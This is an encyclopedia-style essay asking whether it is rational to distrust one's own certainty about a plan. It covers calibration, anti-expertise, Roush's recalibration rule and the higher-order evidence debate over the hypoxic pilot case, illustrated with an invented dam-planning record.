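# Is It Rational to Distrust Your Own Certainty About the Best Plan?

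## What it means to treat certainty as a warning sign

An agent (a person, or an organisation that acts as one) treats certainty as a warning sign if its policy is to take feeling sure about the best plan as a reason to check again, lower its confidence, or choose a plan it can undo. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied parts of this policy, mostly under other names.

Suppose a water planner has to supply a growing region for the next century. After studying the river and working through the figures, the planner is sure that one large dam is better than a series of smaller works. Unlike the dam, the smaller works could be stopped or changed after a few years. Under the policy, the planner's certainty is itself a reason to pause before construction begins.

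Real planners face similar choices. Jeuland and Whittington (2015) modelled dams on the Blue Nile in Ethiopia and found that no single investment plan performed best across a range of plausible future river flows. The large dam could still be the best bet on average, but a planner who is certain of this must rely on a view about which futures are likely, and that view may change. Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019) point out in *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning* that a dam may last 100 years, and new climate observations will keep arriving throughout that time.

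### A trigger and two responses

Under this policy, an agent that feels certain can respond in its beliefs and in its actions. It can lower the probability it gives to "the dam is best" or recheck its reasoning. It can also wait or choose an option it can reverse.

A medical case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* illustrates this response as applied to a belief. A doctor has just diagnosed an embolism, a blockage in a blood vessel, when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. If she is rational, she will feel some pressure to trust the diagnosis a little less, and to recheck her work or ask a colleague. Few people would disagree. Her lack of sleep is a reason to doubt her judgement whatever she concluded, but the planner may have slept well and have only the certainty to go on. Much of the dispute is about whether a feeling of certainty can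 be a reason for self-doubt in the way that 36 hours without sleep is. Some warnings can also reasonably be ignored. The same entry describes someone who is told that he has swallowed a hallucinogen by a smirking man known for practical jokes, and who may reasonably carry on as before.

An agent can adopt one response without the other. The planner might drop from 95% to 70% and order the dam anyway, because the smaller works cost twice as much or because a drought leaves no time. Or the planner might stay at 95% and still build in stages, because the remaining 5% is the chance of an irreparable loss. In *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty*, the philosopher Sergiu Spatan (2024) describes two doctors, Sarah and Hannah, who have both had a certain disease and believe on very good evidence that the chance of catching it again is 0.001%. A second infection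 would hardly matter to Sarah, but it would kill Hannah. Hannah takes every available precaution without changing her estimate of the odds. So an argument for choosing reversible plans doesn't by itself show that anyone should be less confident.

### Certainty, credence and the record

Felt certainty is the experience of being sure. Spatan gives the example of a traveller who locks the front door, worries about the stove, goes back to check and then leaves calmly. Spatan takes the unease as a signal that inquiry should continue and the calm as a signal that it can stop. If that is right, treating certainty as a warning sign is rather odd, because it makes a signal to stop looking into a reason to look again.

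Credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent assigns to a claim. One way to measure it is through bets. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty*, someone who regards $0.80 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if Berlin is the capital of Germany has a credence of 0.8 in that claim.

Spatan's examples are enough to make it unsafe to infer people's probability estimates directly from how certain they feel, although the cases are invented and their force depends on whether the reader finds them believable. They challenge the idea that felt certainty is credence experienced from the inside. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a similar view, on which feelings of uncertainty come directly from estimates of likelihood. In one example, a woman called Clotilde reads that the chance of writing her signature exactly the same way twice is 0.001%, and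 she feels certain that it will never happen. Later that day she buys a lottery ticket with the same chance of winning, but does not feel certain that she will lose. A defender of the probability view can reply that such people do not really hold the estimates they profess, and that Hannah thinks reinfection is likelier than she admits. Spatan answers that even a perfectly rational agent with a still higher estimate of safety could feel unsure if the stakes were extreme.

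Research also suggests that the feeling of certainty responds to things other than evidence. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, note that feelings about one's own thinking correlate with how easily the mind processes a thought. In an experiment by Reber and Schwarz that Spatan recounts, people were more likely to believe statements such as "Lima is in Peru" when the text was in an easy-to-read colour.

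Calibration is how well the probabilities someone gives to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. A forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days for which they announce a 70% chance of rain. Overconfidence means being more certain of one's judgements than their accuracy supports. Psychologists commonly measure it by subtracting the share of correct answers from average confidence, as *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* does.

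Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. A quiz player who feels surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones has it, even if all her percentages are too high. *Metacognition about the past and future* describes how a person can be calibrated without any discrimination, by working out her average success rate and stating that number every time.

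### Risk and deep uncertainty

How far an agent can check its certainty against a record depends on the kind of problem it faces. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", which can be measured, from "uncertainty", which can't. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six on a fair die. The chance that a particular house will burn can't be calculated from first principles, but an insurer can estimate it by counting fires across thousands of houses. A champagne maker can likewise count burst bottles and treat them as a fixed cost. But a manufacturer considering a large factory expansion has nothing comparable to count, because the situation is nearly unique.

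Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. An eighteen-year-old choosing a profession is in roughly this position because she has no good model of the labour market forty years out, no probabilities for how it will change, and not much idea of what she will care about at fifty. The water planner also faces deep uncertainty. RAND argues that water planners can no longer rely only on methods based on a system's history, and should also test plans against a wide range of conceivable futures.

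Knight also separated forming an estimate from judging how much the estimate is worth, and thought that action depends as much on confidence in an opinion as on the opinion itself. Yet he wrote that the confidence people feel is "in large measure independent of the 'true value' of the judgments". This is an early statement of the worry behind the policy of treating certainty as a warning sign, though he offered it as an observation about people in general and gave no data for it.

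### Three claims about certainty

Someone who says "I distrust my own certainty" could mean at least three things.

The *discount claim* is that judgements held with certainty are right less often than the certainty implies. The much stronger *reversal claim* is that such judgements are right less often than judgements held with less confidence. The *faulty-process claim* is that felt certainty shows that the reasoning went wrong, for instance because the planner never considered a third option.

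Suppose the planner has kept a record of 100 past judgements (the figures are invented). The planner felt certain about 40 of them, and 28 of those (70%) were right. Of the other 60, 33 (55%) were right. If "certain" meant 95%, then 38 of the 40 should have been right, ten more than actually were. So the discount claim holds, but the reversal claim fails, because the certain judgements were still right more often than the rest. These numbers are not enough to settle the faulty-process claim, because the 12 errors could have come from options that the planner overlooked, or from decent reasoning about hard questions by someone who says "certain" too easily.

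The discount claim justifies lowering the stated probability from the 95% that the feeling suggests to 70%. The Brier score measures the improvement. It is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. If the planner gave 55% to each of the 60 other judgements, the scores for the whole record are as follows.

| What the planner says when certain | Brier score, all 100 judgements |
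|---|---|
| 95% (takes the feeling at face value) | 0.2575 |
| 70% (corrects for the record) | 0.2325 |
| 50% (treats certainty as worthless) | 0.2485 |
| 30% (bets against the feeling) | 0.2965 |

Even the planner who overcorrects to 50% does better than the one who trusts the feeling completely. So does a planner who ignores the feeling and says 61%, the overall success rate, every time (0.2379). The best of these approaches still uses the feeling, because it carries some information, though less than it seems to. The discount claim also gives no reason to drop the dam, which may well remain the best option at 70%.

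If the reversal claim were true, the planner's certainty would count against the dam, and a plan that inspired only mild enthusiasm would be the better bet, other things being equal. For the claim to hold in this record, fewer than 22 of the 40 certain answers would have to be correct. Even 21 out of 40 is more often right than wrong, so the planner should bet against certain judgements on yes-or-no questions only if fewer than 20 were right. When there are many plans to choose from, learning that the dam is probably not best does not tell the planner which other plan is. Fleming and Lau (2014) also give a reason to doubt the claim. They write in *How to measure metacognition* that healthy people are in general more likely to be correct when they are confident, at least if their confidence is at all sensitive to their accuracy. However, they are discussing tasks such as perception and memory,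 which are very different from century-long plans.

The faulty-process claim justifies looking for the fault, by listing the options left out or asking what would have to be true for the smaller works to win. It does not justify lowering confidence by a fixed amount, and if the search finds nothing, the planner may remain certain. The legibility experiment gives the claim some support, since the colour of the ink is irrelevant to where Lima is. But it shows only that ease sometimes inflates belief, not that certainty usually marks a mistake. *Feelings of (Un)Certainty and Margins for Error* argues nearly the opposite for ordinary perception: in a normal context, feeling certain about what one sees tracks safe beliefs, roughly those that could not easily have been wrong.

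Which claim is true also affects where a planner should spend effort. Suppose a recheck catches half of all errors. Rechecking the 40 certain judgements would catch 6 mistakes, about one for every seven checks. Rechecking the other 60 would catch 13 or 14, more than one for every five. So unless the reversal claim is true, a planner with time for only a few checks should start with the judgements that don't feel certain, provided the stakes are equal. The best reason to check the certain ones is that they might otherwise go unchecked. If Spatan is right about what the feelings do, unease already prompts people to recheck, but nothing prompts them to recheck errors that feel like knowledge.

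All of this assumes that a planner's judgements form a class that one can sensibly count, and Knight would have had doubts about that. He thought it meaningless to speak of an objective probability that a one-off business judgement is correct. He did allow that people form some opinion of a person's judgement, including their own, by grouping that person's past decisions. He even considered grouping predictions by the strength of the feeling behind them, as the 100-judgement record does, but cut the discussion short before it became "a catalogue of superstitions". His doubt has some force, because few planners choose more than a handful of large dams in a career, so most of any such record will consist of judgements about other things.

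### Ideal and fallible reasoners

Whether the policy is rational depends partly on who is following it. An ideal reasoner draws exactly the conclusions that the evidence supports, keeps its credences consistent with the laws of probability and knows what those credences are. If such a reasoner gives the dam 95%, that figure already allows for thin data and for options that nobody has thought of yet, so it has no reason to lower the figure further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a reasoner cannot consistently regard its own present credence as too high. It might still build in stages to limit the harm from a mistake and to learn more along the way, but it would not treat its certainty as a warning sign.

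A fallible reasoner, unlike an ideal one, has some credences that are too high and can't reliably tell which from how they feel. For this reasoner the policy is a working rule, and it should be judged by its results over all the occasions on which it applies. In the planner's record, it would catch at most 12 errors and delay 28 sound judgements for no benefit. The checks are also fallible, since the planner usually runs them with the same mind that made the mistake. The rule could still be worth having as a way to compensate for imperfect judgement. But a proof about ideal reasoners does not settle what a tired planner should do, nor do data on human overconfidence show that self-distrust makes sense from the reasoner's own point of view.

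Philosophical argument can test whether self-distrust is coherent, and decision theory and modelling can work out when caution is worthwhile, given certain assumptions. Neither approach can establish how often real people's certainty misleads them. Laboratory experiments measure this using questions with known answers, and studies of experts measure it using forecasts in their own fields. Records of finished projects are closest to the planner's problem, but they seldom show how the rejected plan would have done. Trials of remedies test whether acting on doubt improves anything.

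## Whether self-doubt is coherent

Doubting another person's judgement raises no logical difficulty. An engineer can say of a colleague, "She is sure the dam is best, and she is wrong", and may well be right. If the colleague says, "I am sure the dam is best, and I am wrong", something is wrong with her remark, even though it describes the same possible situation. A planner who treats certainty as a warning sign wants to make a milder claim, "I am sure the dam is best, but I am probably surer than I should be." Whether this claim avoids the problem depends on what coherence requires. Here, credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability.

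### Anti-expertise

The philosopher Roy Sorensen studied an extreme form of self-doubt he called anti-expertise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an anti-expert about a claim as a person who either believes the claim though it is false or does not believe it though it is true. Sorensen pointed out that a consistent person who knows exactly what she believes cannot believe that she is an anti-expert about a claim.

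Suppose she believes that the dam is best. Because she knows her own mind, she also believes that she believes it. She can't accept "I believe it and it is false", because she thinks it is true, or "I do not believe it and it is true", because she knows she believes it. Now suppose she does not believe that the dam is best. To consider herself an anti-expert, she would have to believe that it is best, but she doesn't. She may still be an anti-expert, because the proof limits only what she can believe about herself.

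Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, extend the result from outright belief to credence, and from perfect to decent but imperfect self-knowledge. They distinguish evidence that a faculty is unreliable, meaning that it does not track the truth particularly well, from evidence that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. They think the two call for very different responses, and they prove limits on how far a person can reasonably consider herself mistaken about a subject. A person with evidence that she is an anti-expert should change her opinions until she no longer has to think of herself as one.

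Not everyone accepts that advice. Several philosophers have suggested that the evidence of a person's incompetence could be so overwhelming that they should believe it even if that makes their beliefs incoherent. Bommarito (2010) argues in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* that in some cases real people become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts.

### A more modest doubt

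Most people who distrust their certainty think there is a small but uncomfortable chance that they are badly wrong, not that they are usually wrong. The same difficulty arises here, and the proof is short. Let q be "the dam is best".

1. The planner's credence in q is above 0.99.
2. She is also more than 5% confident that she is badly wrong about q. To be badly wrong is to have a credence above 0.99 when q is false, or below 0.01 when q is true.
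3. She knows her own credences perfectly, so she is certain that her credence in q is above 0.99 and gives no probability to its being below 0.01.
4. The only way left for her to be badly wrong is for q to be false, so her confidence that she is badly wrong equals her credence that q is false.
5. That credence must therefore be above 0.05, which puts her credence in q below 0.95 and contradicts step 1.

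Allowing for imperfect self-knowledge hardly helps. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.001 probability that her credence in q is below 0.01. Her confidence that she is badly wrong can then be at most about 1.1%. For it to reach 5%, she would have to think there was at least a 4% chance that she was, without realising it, nearly certain that the dam was *not* best. Most of her doubt would then be about her own mind.

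The statement "I am 99% sure, and there is a 5% chance that I am wrong" is obviously contradictory. Surprisingly, a sensible-sounding admission of fallibility turns out to contain the same contradiction.

### A forecaster who expects to be right

The proof concerns one claim at a time, but a similar limit applies to the planner's doubt about her judgements in general. She can't coherently give a probability of 0.95 to each of 40 judgements while expecting only 28 of them to be right. The expected number of correct judgements is the sum of their probabilities, which is 38, however the judgements are related to one another.

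In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid proved a much stronger result of this kind. It concerns a forecaster who announces probabilities one after another and learns each outcome before the next announcement, as a weather forecaster does. If her probabilities are coherent, she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. The theorem does not guarantee that she will be.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, a coherent forecaster therefore must not revise her probabilities because of a finite record, however strongly it suggests that she is miscalibrated. Suppose a planner treats her 40 judgements as independent and gives each a 95% chance of being right. By her own figures, the chance of getting 28 or fewer right is about one in 2.7 million. If that happens, she must still call it bad luck and give the forty-first judgement a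 95% chance as well.

She would have done better to start with some credence in the hypothesis that her judgement was worse than it felt. Her errors would then have raised that credence, and she would have lowered her later forecasts. A coherent agent can therefore learn from a bad record, but only if her original probabilities allowed for the possibility that her judgement was poor.

### Synchronic Reflection

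The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a person should defer to her future credences: if she learned that tomorrow she would give a claim 0.8, she should give it 0.8 today. There are exceptions, such as Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens would entrance him. The version for the present moment, Synchronic Reflection, seems harder to escape:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

The vertical bar means "given that". On the supposition that her present credence in q is x, a person's credence in q should be x. The philosopher David Christensen calls this principle Self-Respect, since a person who violates it disapproves of her own current opinion. A self-doubter seems to do just that. She seems to hold an inequality that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Refraction:

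P(q | P(q) = x) < x

A planner who is coherent and knows her own credences with certainty can't have this kind of self-doubt. If her credence in q is 0.95 and she is certain of this, then supposing that it is 0.95 adds nothing to what she already takes for granted. Her credence in q on that supposition is therefore still 0.95, whereas self-doubt would require it to be lower.

Slightly imperfect self-knowledge makes little difference here too. If she is 99% sure that her credence in q is 0.95, and she is right, the laws of probability require her credence in q, conditional on its being 0.95, to lie between about 0.949 and 0.960. That range excludes 0.70, the figure she might think more accurate if she doubts her own judgment.

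Sherrilyn Roush, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, doubts that the result deserves much weight. A person can know exactly what she believes and still wonder whether she ought to believe it. *Second Guessing* (Roush 2009) attributes the clash to how probability theory represents perfect knowledge. Giving a claim a probability of exactly 1 automatically makes it irrelevant to every other claim, so "my credence is 0.95" can no longer be evidence of anything. Roush also denies that rationality requires perfect knowledge of one's own beliefs, arguing that what someone believes is an empirical matter, like how many people have swine flu.

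### Revising without a reason

Roush mainly objects that these proofs leave a person with no good response to evidence that her judgement is unreliable. She can admit that she is unreliable, which gives her a reason to revise but makes her incoherent. She can revise without admitting it, which keeps her coherent but leaves her with no reason for the revision. Or she can neither admit it nor revise, which ignores the evidence.

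Egan and Elga answer that she should conclude that she *has been* an anti-expert and change her mind on that basis. Roush replies that a past fault gives her no reason to revise her beliefs now, unless she thinks she still has it.

In one of Egan and Elga's examples, a teacher with a failing memory believes that a student's name is Sarah, then hears someone call her Kate. If he has already allowed for his poor memory and is only 90% sure of "Sarah", hearing "Kate" will shake his belief more than if he were still 99% sure. Roush agrees, but points out that counterevidence always has more effect on a weaker opinion. The example doesn't explain why news about his memory should lower his confidence from 99% to 90%, which was the original question.

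### Roush's recalibration rule

Roush's solution is to compare two kinds of probability. One is the person's credence. The other is the objective probability that a claim is true when she holds it with that credence, which Roush writes as PR(q | P(q) = x) = y. As x varies, the values of y trace out her calibration curve. If the claims to which the planner gives 0.90 turn out true 57% of the time, then her curve passes through 0.57 at x = 0.90. (The 0.57 comes from research on expert judgement.)

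To connect the two, Roush uses the Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis formulated: a person's credence in a claim should match what she takes its objective chance to be. Someone who thinks a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should give heads a credence of 0.5. Applied to the person's own record, this becomes a rule that Roush calls Cal:

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

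When the planner learns that her credence is 0.90 and that her hit rate at that level is 0.57, she should lower her credence to 0.57. Roush calls the rule Re-Cal when it is used to revise credence over time. The rule can also raise a credence if the person's hit rate at that level is higher than the credence itself.

The quick version of this argument has a gap. If the planner has a credence of 0.90 in q, and the objective probability of q *given* that credence is 0.57, it does not strictly follow that the objective probability of q is 0.57. Roush closes the gap with a conditional form of Lewis's principle: if a condition holds, and the objective probability of q given that condition is y, then one's credence in q should be y. Cal is the case where the condition is the person's own credence.

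Cal is compatible with some forms of Self-Respect. In Roush's example, a witness is 95% sure that John is the murderer. Noticing that she is 95% sure gives her no reason to change her mind until she also learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Roush keeps the principle that one's credence is not *by itself* a reason to have a different one, but rejects the stronger principle that one should stand by it whatever else one learns. Likewise, a planner's certainty is a warning sign only in combination with evidence about how her certain judgements have fared.

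Roush argues that the rule does not start a regress, because each further round of doubt needs a narrower set of past cases. Once the planner has moved from 0.90 to 0.57, the relevant cases are those in which she began at 0.90 *and* corrected to 0.57, rather than all those in which she was 0.57 confident. She probably has few such cases or none. She should stop when her evidence runs out, which Roush suspects often happens after a single step.

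Roush also claims that the doubting state is coherent, provided the person is not absolutely certain of both her credence and her hit rate. A planner can have a credence of 0.90 and think it likely that her hit rate is 0.57 without violating the laws of probability, because those laws do not specify how credences must relate to objective probabilities. The planner does violate the Principal Principle, and Re-Cal is meant to correct that violation.

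The arithmetic allows this only if the planner did not already believe what she learns. Suppose her credence in q is 0.90 and her credences obey Cal. She can then give at most about 23% credence to the claim that her hit rate is 0.57, since anything higher would pull her credence in q below 0.90. If she now learns that the claim is true, she can condition on it in the ordinary way and arrive at 0.57. But if she was already 95% sure of the claim and her credence in q was still 0.90, coherence would require her credence in q, given the claim, to be at least about 0.895. Conditioning on the claim would then barely change her credence in q. She should still change it, because she is violating the Principal Principle, but ordinary learning from evidence cannot explain how she would reach 0.57.

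The Stanford entry describes another way to make self-doubt coherent, in which a person compares her credence with what a maximally rational person's would be on the same evidence. The planner can have a credence of 0.95 and consistently think that such a person's would be 0.70, because the two credences belong to different people. Roush's practical objection is that researchers can measure calibration curves but would have trouble finding enough maximally rational people to study.

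### When the record is uncertain

People rarely know their hit rate exactly, so Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, gives a version of the rule that averages two credences. One is the credence that would be right if the evidence about reliability holds, and the other is the credence that would be right if it doesn't. Each is weighted by the probability of that case. Her example is a pilot who is sure she has enough fuel, but who may be short of oxygen and so may have miscalculated. Roush supposes that if the pilot's reasoning has gone wrong, the true probability that she has enough fuel could be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5.

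| Initial credence | Probability that the reasoning was reliable | Revised credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.745 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | any | 0.50 |

Doubt about reliability changes the highest credences most and leaves a credence of 0.5 unchanged. The planner can use the same method if she isn't sure that her record, which consists mostly of smaller decisions, applies to a large dam. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that it applies, and that her credence should be 0.57 if it does and 0.90 if it doesn't. Her revised credence is 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 0.70.

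The result depends heavily on the fallback figure. An average of 0.5 is reasonable when the question is whether there is enough fuel. If the dam is one of six designs and the planner's reasoning was worthless, a figure nearer one in six is more sensible. A planner at 0.99 who gave her reasoning an even chance of being reliable would then drop to about 0.58 instead of 0.745. Roush's formula can include such information, but the person has to supply it.

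### Felt certainty as an instrument reading

The discussion so far has treated the planner's certainty as a credence. But her feeling of being sure can differ from the probability she assigns after reflection, which suggests a simpler solution. She can treat the feeling as an instrument reading and her credence as the conclusion she draws from it.

The comparison is familiar in philosophy. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether a person should treat the outputs of her own faculties like thermometer readings, as more or less reliable signs of the facts. White's question is about beliefs, and Roush's rule takes a credence as its input, so using a feeling instead goes beyond both.

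Let F be "I feel certain that the dam is best". The planner can hold that

P(q | F) = 0.57

This differs from Refraction, despite the resemblance, because the condition is about a feeling rather than her credence in q. Suppose she knows for certain that she has the feeling. Her credence in q is then 0.57, and if she also knows that her credence is 0.57, she satisfies Synchronic Reflection at that value. She never has to think her present credence is too high. She distrusts the feeling, as someone might distrust a thermometer that runs three degrees warm, and she has already corrected for it.

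She also doesn't have to think that feeling certain counts against the dam. On the invented record of 100 judgements, learning that she feels certain should raise her credence from 0.61, her overall success rate, to 0.70. If her hit rate when certain is 0.57, whether the feeling is a good or bad sign depends on her overall success rate. It is a mildly good sign if half of all her comparable judgements are right, and a bad sign if 65% are, in which case the reversal claim is true.

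This way out requires a real difference between the feeling and the credence. If Carruthers is right that feelings of uncertainty come directly from estimates of likelihood, F may be little more than a report that her credence is high, and the old difficulty returns. The way out also requires that facts about one's own mind can be evidence about the world. Lasonen Aarnio argues that they can be, because a person whose states are not perfectly transparent to her can get more evidence about whether something is true by learning that she is confident of it.

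White's different worry is that if I am one thermometer among others, I seemingly can't trust my convictions over yours unless I already have reason to think I am more likely to be right. White thinks the predicament may be less bad than it looks. Roush accepts the symmetry but denies that it settles what to do when two equally reliable people disagree. Suppose two planners each have a hit rate of 57%, and one feels certain about the dam while the other feels certain about the smaller works. The plans can't both have a 57% chance of being the single best one, since the total would be 114%. The planners need further information, such as how often each has been right when the other disagreed.

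A more serious objection is that the planner has the river studies as well as her feeling, and a rational credence should reflect all her evidence. If she could work out exactly how strongly the studies support the dam, her feeling about them would add nothing, just as an unreliable calculator's agreement adds nothing for someone who already knows the sum. An ideal reasoner could always work this out. The planner can't, because the evidence is too complicated for her to weigh directly. Her feeling is the best summary of it she has, so it is useful for her to treat that feeling as an instrument reading.

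Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) shows that the approach is hard to extend to reasoning itself. It works well for perception. Suppose someone thinks a wall is 50% likely to be red, sees it as red, and then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance. She should go back to 50%, or to 80% if she started there. But suppose the planner's reading is "the studies support the dam". She can learn something from this reading only if she starts out unsure whether they do. If she starts at 50-50 between strong support for the dam and equally strong support for the alternative, it seems that her credence that the dam is the better plan, given the studies alone, should also be 50%. The studies alone then support neither plan, and once she realises this, she can hardly judge that they support the dam.

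The planner can avoid that problem if her feeling is a reading about rivers and costs, and not about what it is rational to believe. Schoenfield's own suggestion is similar. She distinguishes the credence a person would report at once from the one they would reach after careful and unlimited reflection. In their quick credence, the person treats the reflective one as an expert, but stops doing so on learning that they reflected under bad conditions. Schoenfield means this to describe what real people do when they give up a belief, and accepts that the reflective credence will not always change as standard probability theory requires.

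Elga (2005) describes how people who know that most of us overrate ourselves can move back and forth between a reflective state that corrects for this bias and an unreflective one that does not. A planner might write down a confidence of 0.57 in her report and feel completely certain again later that day.

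## Whether evidence of unreliability should lower confidence

A planner can coherently distrust her feeling of certainty, but it doesn't follow that she should, even when she has good evidence that her reasoning is unreliable. Philosophers have mostly debated this using one example, which goes back to an unpublished paper by Adam Elga.

### The hypoxia case

*An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) describes a pilot, Aisha, who wonders mid-flight whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials, gauges and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99, but working out which takes a complex calculation. She does it and concludes that she has enough fuel, which is in fact the answer the evidence supports. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at great risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning. She knows that pilots who do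 this kind of calculation at that altitude get the right answer only 50% of the time. How confident should she now be that she has enough fuel?

Aisha feels clear-headed, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* points out that people with hypoxia do too. The feeling would be evidence that she is unimpaired only if healthy pilots had it more often than impaired ones. If both always have it, and she gave herself an even chance of being impaired before considering how she felt, she should still do so afterwards. Repeating the calculation would not help much either. In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) describes a climber who checks an anchor and rope several times before learning that mild hypoxia may have set in. The hypoxia could have spoiled every check.

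The readings are Aisha's first-order evidence, because they bear directly on the fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she has reasoned. It differs from more familiar grounds for doubt because Aisha has to doubt whether her belief was ever reasonable. By contrast, someone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall stops trusting that the wall is red, but can still think it was reasonable to believe so before. David Christensen also points out that someone looking at the same readings on the ground has no reason to share Aisha's doubt.

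The case is puzzling because the altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Ye makes the same point in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* with a detective who has good evidence that Jack is a murderer, then learns that a drug has made his judgements about murder cases no more reliable than coin flips, though they feel normal. He shouldn't conclude that Jack's guilt was a poor explanation of the fingerprints, because the drug didn't change the fingerprints. His total evidence therefore still seems to support Jack's guilt, but it also supports the claim that he reached that belief by something like a coin flip. Ye sees a conflict here between two plausible principles. One is that a belief is rational if and only if the believer's total evidence supports it. The other is that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that an unreliable process produced it.

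Calibrationists think Aisha should lower her confidence about the fuel to 0.5. Steadfasters think she should stay at 0.99 and remain sure that the readings support that confidence. Level-splitters also think she should stay at 0.99, but that she should doubt whether the readings support it.

### Calibrationism

The best argument for calibrationism begins by supposing that Aisha may rely on her calculation. She could then reason that the readings support "enough fuel", that she reached this answer, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia. A pilot who had got the sum wrong could reason the same way and feel just as sure. Calibrationists conclude that neither pilot may use her answer as evidence that her reasoning was sound.

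The simplest calibrationist rule comes from Roger White, who did not fully endorse it. Under it, a person's credence in a conclusion should equal her prior expected reliability, meaning the chance she would have given herself, before working through the question, of getting it right. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, call this Guess Calibration and use an example to show a flaw in it. Anton, an anaesthetist, has to choose between doses A and B, and correctly judges that the medical evidence favours B. The hospital's chef then tells him that he has slipped him mushrooms that leave doctors in his situation right only 60% of the time. Anna misreads the same evidence as favouring A and is told the same thing. Under Guess Calibration, Anton should be 0.6 confident in B and Anna 0.6 confident in A, and both count as fully rational, even though Anna has misread the evidence.

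Sliwa and Horowitz propose Evidential Calibration instead. When the evidence favours a claim over its denial, a person's credence in the claim should equal the expected reliability of her educated guess that it is true. On this rule, both doctors should have a credence of 0.6 in B, so Anna has made a mistake. But she could not discover her mistake by applying the rule, because she would first have to work out which dose the evidence favours, which she got wrong. Evidential Calibration is therefore better as a standard for judging reasoners than as advice to them. A planner who wants a rule she can follow would have to use something closer to Guess Calibration.

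Under both rules, the strength of the first-order evidence makes no difference. Anton's confidence in B should be 0.6 whether the medical evidence supports B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this, pointing out that a correct mathematical result has the strongest possible support, yet doubts about one's arithmetic undermine confidence in it as easily as in anything else.

A calibrationist must also account for base rates, meaning how often each answer is correct in general. Suppose Anton knew before looking at the evidence that 80% of such patients need dose B, and his judgement is 60% reliable whichever dose is right. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in B should be about 0.86 if he concludes B, and still about 0.73 if he concludes A. If he relied on the 60% figure alone, his credence would be wrong in both cases.

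### Steadfast views

Steadfasters such as Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies reply that Aisha's confidence is already justified, because the readings support "enough fuel" to degree 0.99 and she drew the right conclusion from them. On their view, her altitude is not evidence about how much fuel she has. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz contrasts cases like hers with ones in which evidence about the reasoner does bear on the question. If the hypothesis is that people rarely make mistakes with statistics, then learning that you have just made one gives you ordinary evidence against it, and nobody thinks you should ignore that.

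Another of Titelbaum's arguments relies on the idea that epistemic akrasia is irrational. A person is epistemically akratic if she holds a belief that she judges to be irrational or unsupported by her evidence. If Aisha's evidence makes it rational to believe that she has enough fuel, and akrasia is never rational, then she can't also rationally believe that her evidence doesn't support that belief. Titelbaum concludes that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality".

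The drawback of the steadfast view is dogmatism. It seems reckless to set off across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers because of a calculation that pilots in this condition get wrong half the time. Smithies softens the view by treating steadfastness as an ideal that ordinary people can't reach. He thinks a real pilot's habits of belief don't follow her evidence closely enough to justify her in trusting them, and that the best she can do is to be akratic. A more practical difficulty is that, on the steadfast view, a pilot who got her sum wrong should also believe what the readings support, and she thinks she already does.

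### Level-splitting and false records

Level-splitters, such as Allen Coates and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, accept that akrasia can be rational. Aisha has evidence about the fuel and evidence about her own reasoning, and level-splitters see no reason why her opinions on these two subjects must fit together. Coates compares this with ethics, where it can be true that Sally ought to do something and also ought to believe she has most reason not to do it.

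Lasonen-Aarnio argues for the view by trying to build a consistent set of rules for belief that takes higher-order evidence into account. Suppose one correct rule requires Aisha to believe what her readings support, and another requires her to suspend judgement when she has evidence that her reasoning is flawed. When she has such evidence, she can't obey both. Adding an exception to the first rule or ranking the two rules doesn't solve the problem, because she might get evidence that she has misapplied the amended rule or the ranking. A single "Über-rule" that gave the right response to every possible situation would be too complicated for anyone to grasp, and if evidence of error could never override it, it is hard to see why such evidence should override simpler rules. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when a person has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't.

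Others have tried to rebut this argument. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, and Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, both answer Lasonen-Aarnio directly. Conee contends that one of her supporting arguments depends on an assumption she can't justify. Darren Bradley defends the Über-rule.

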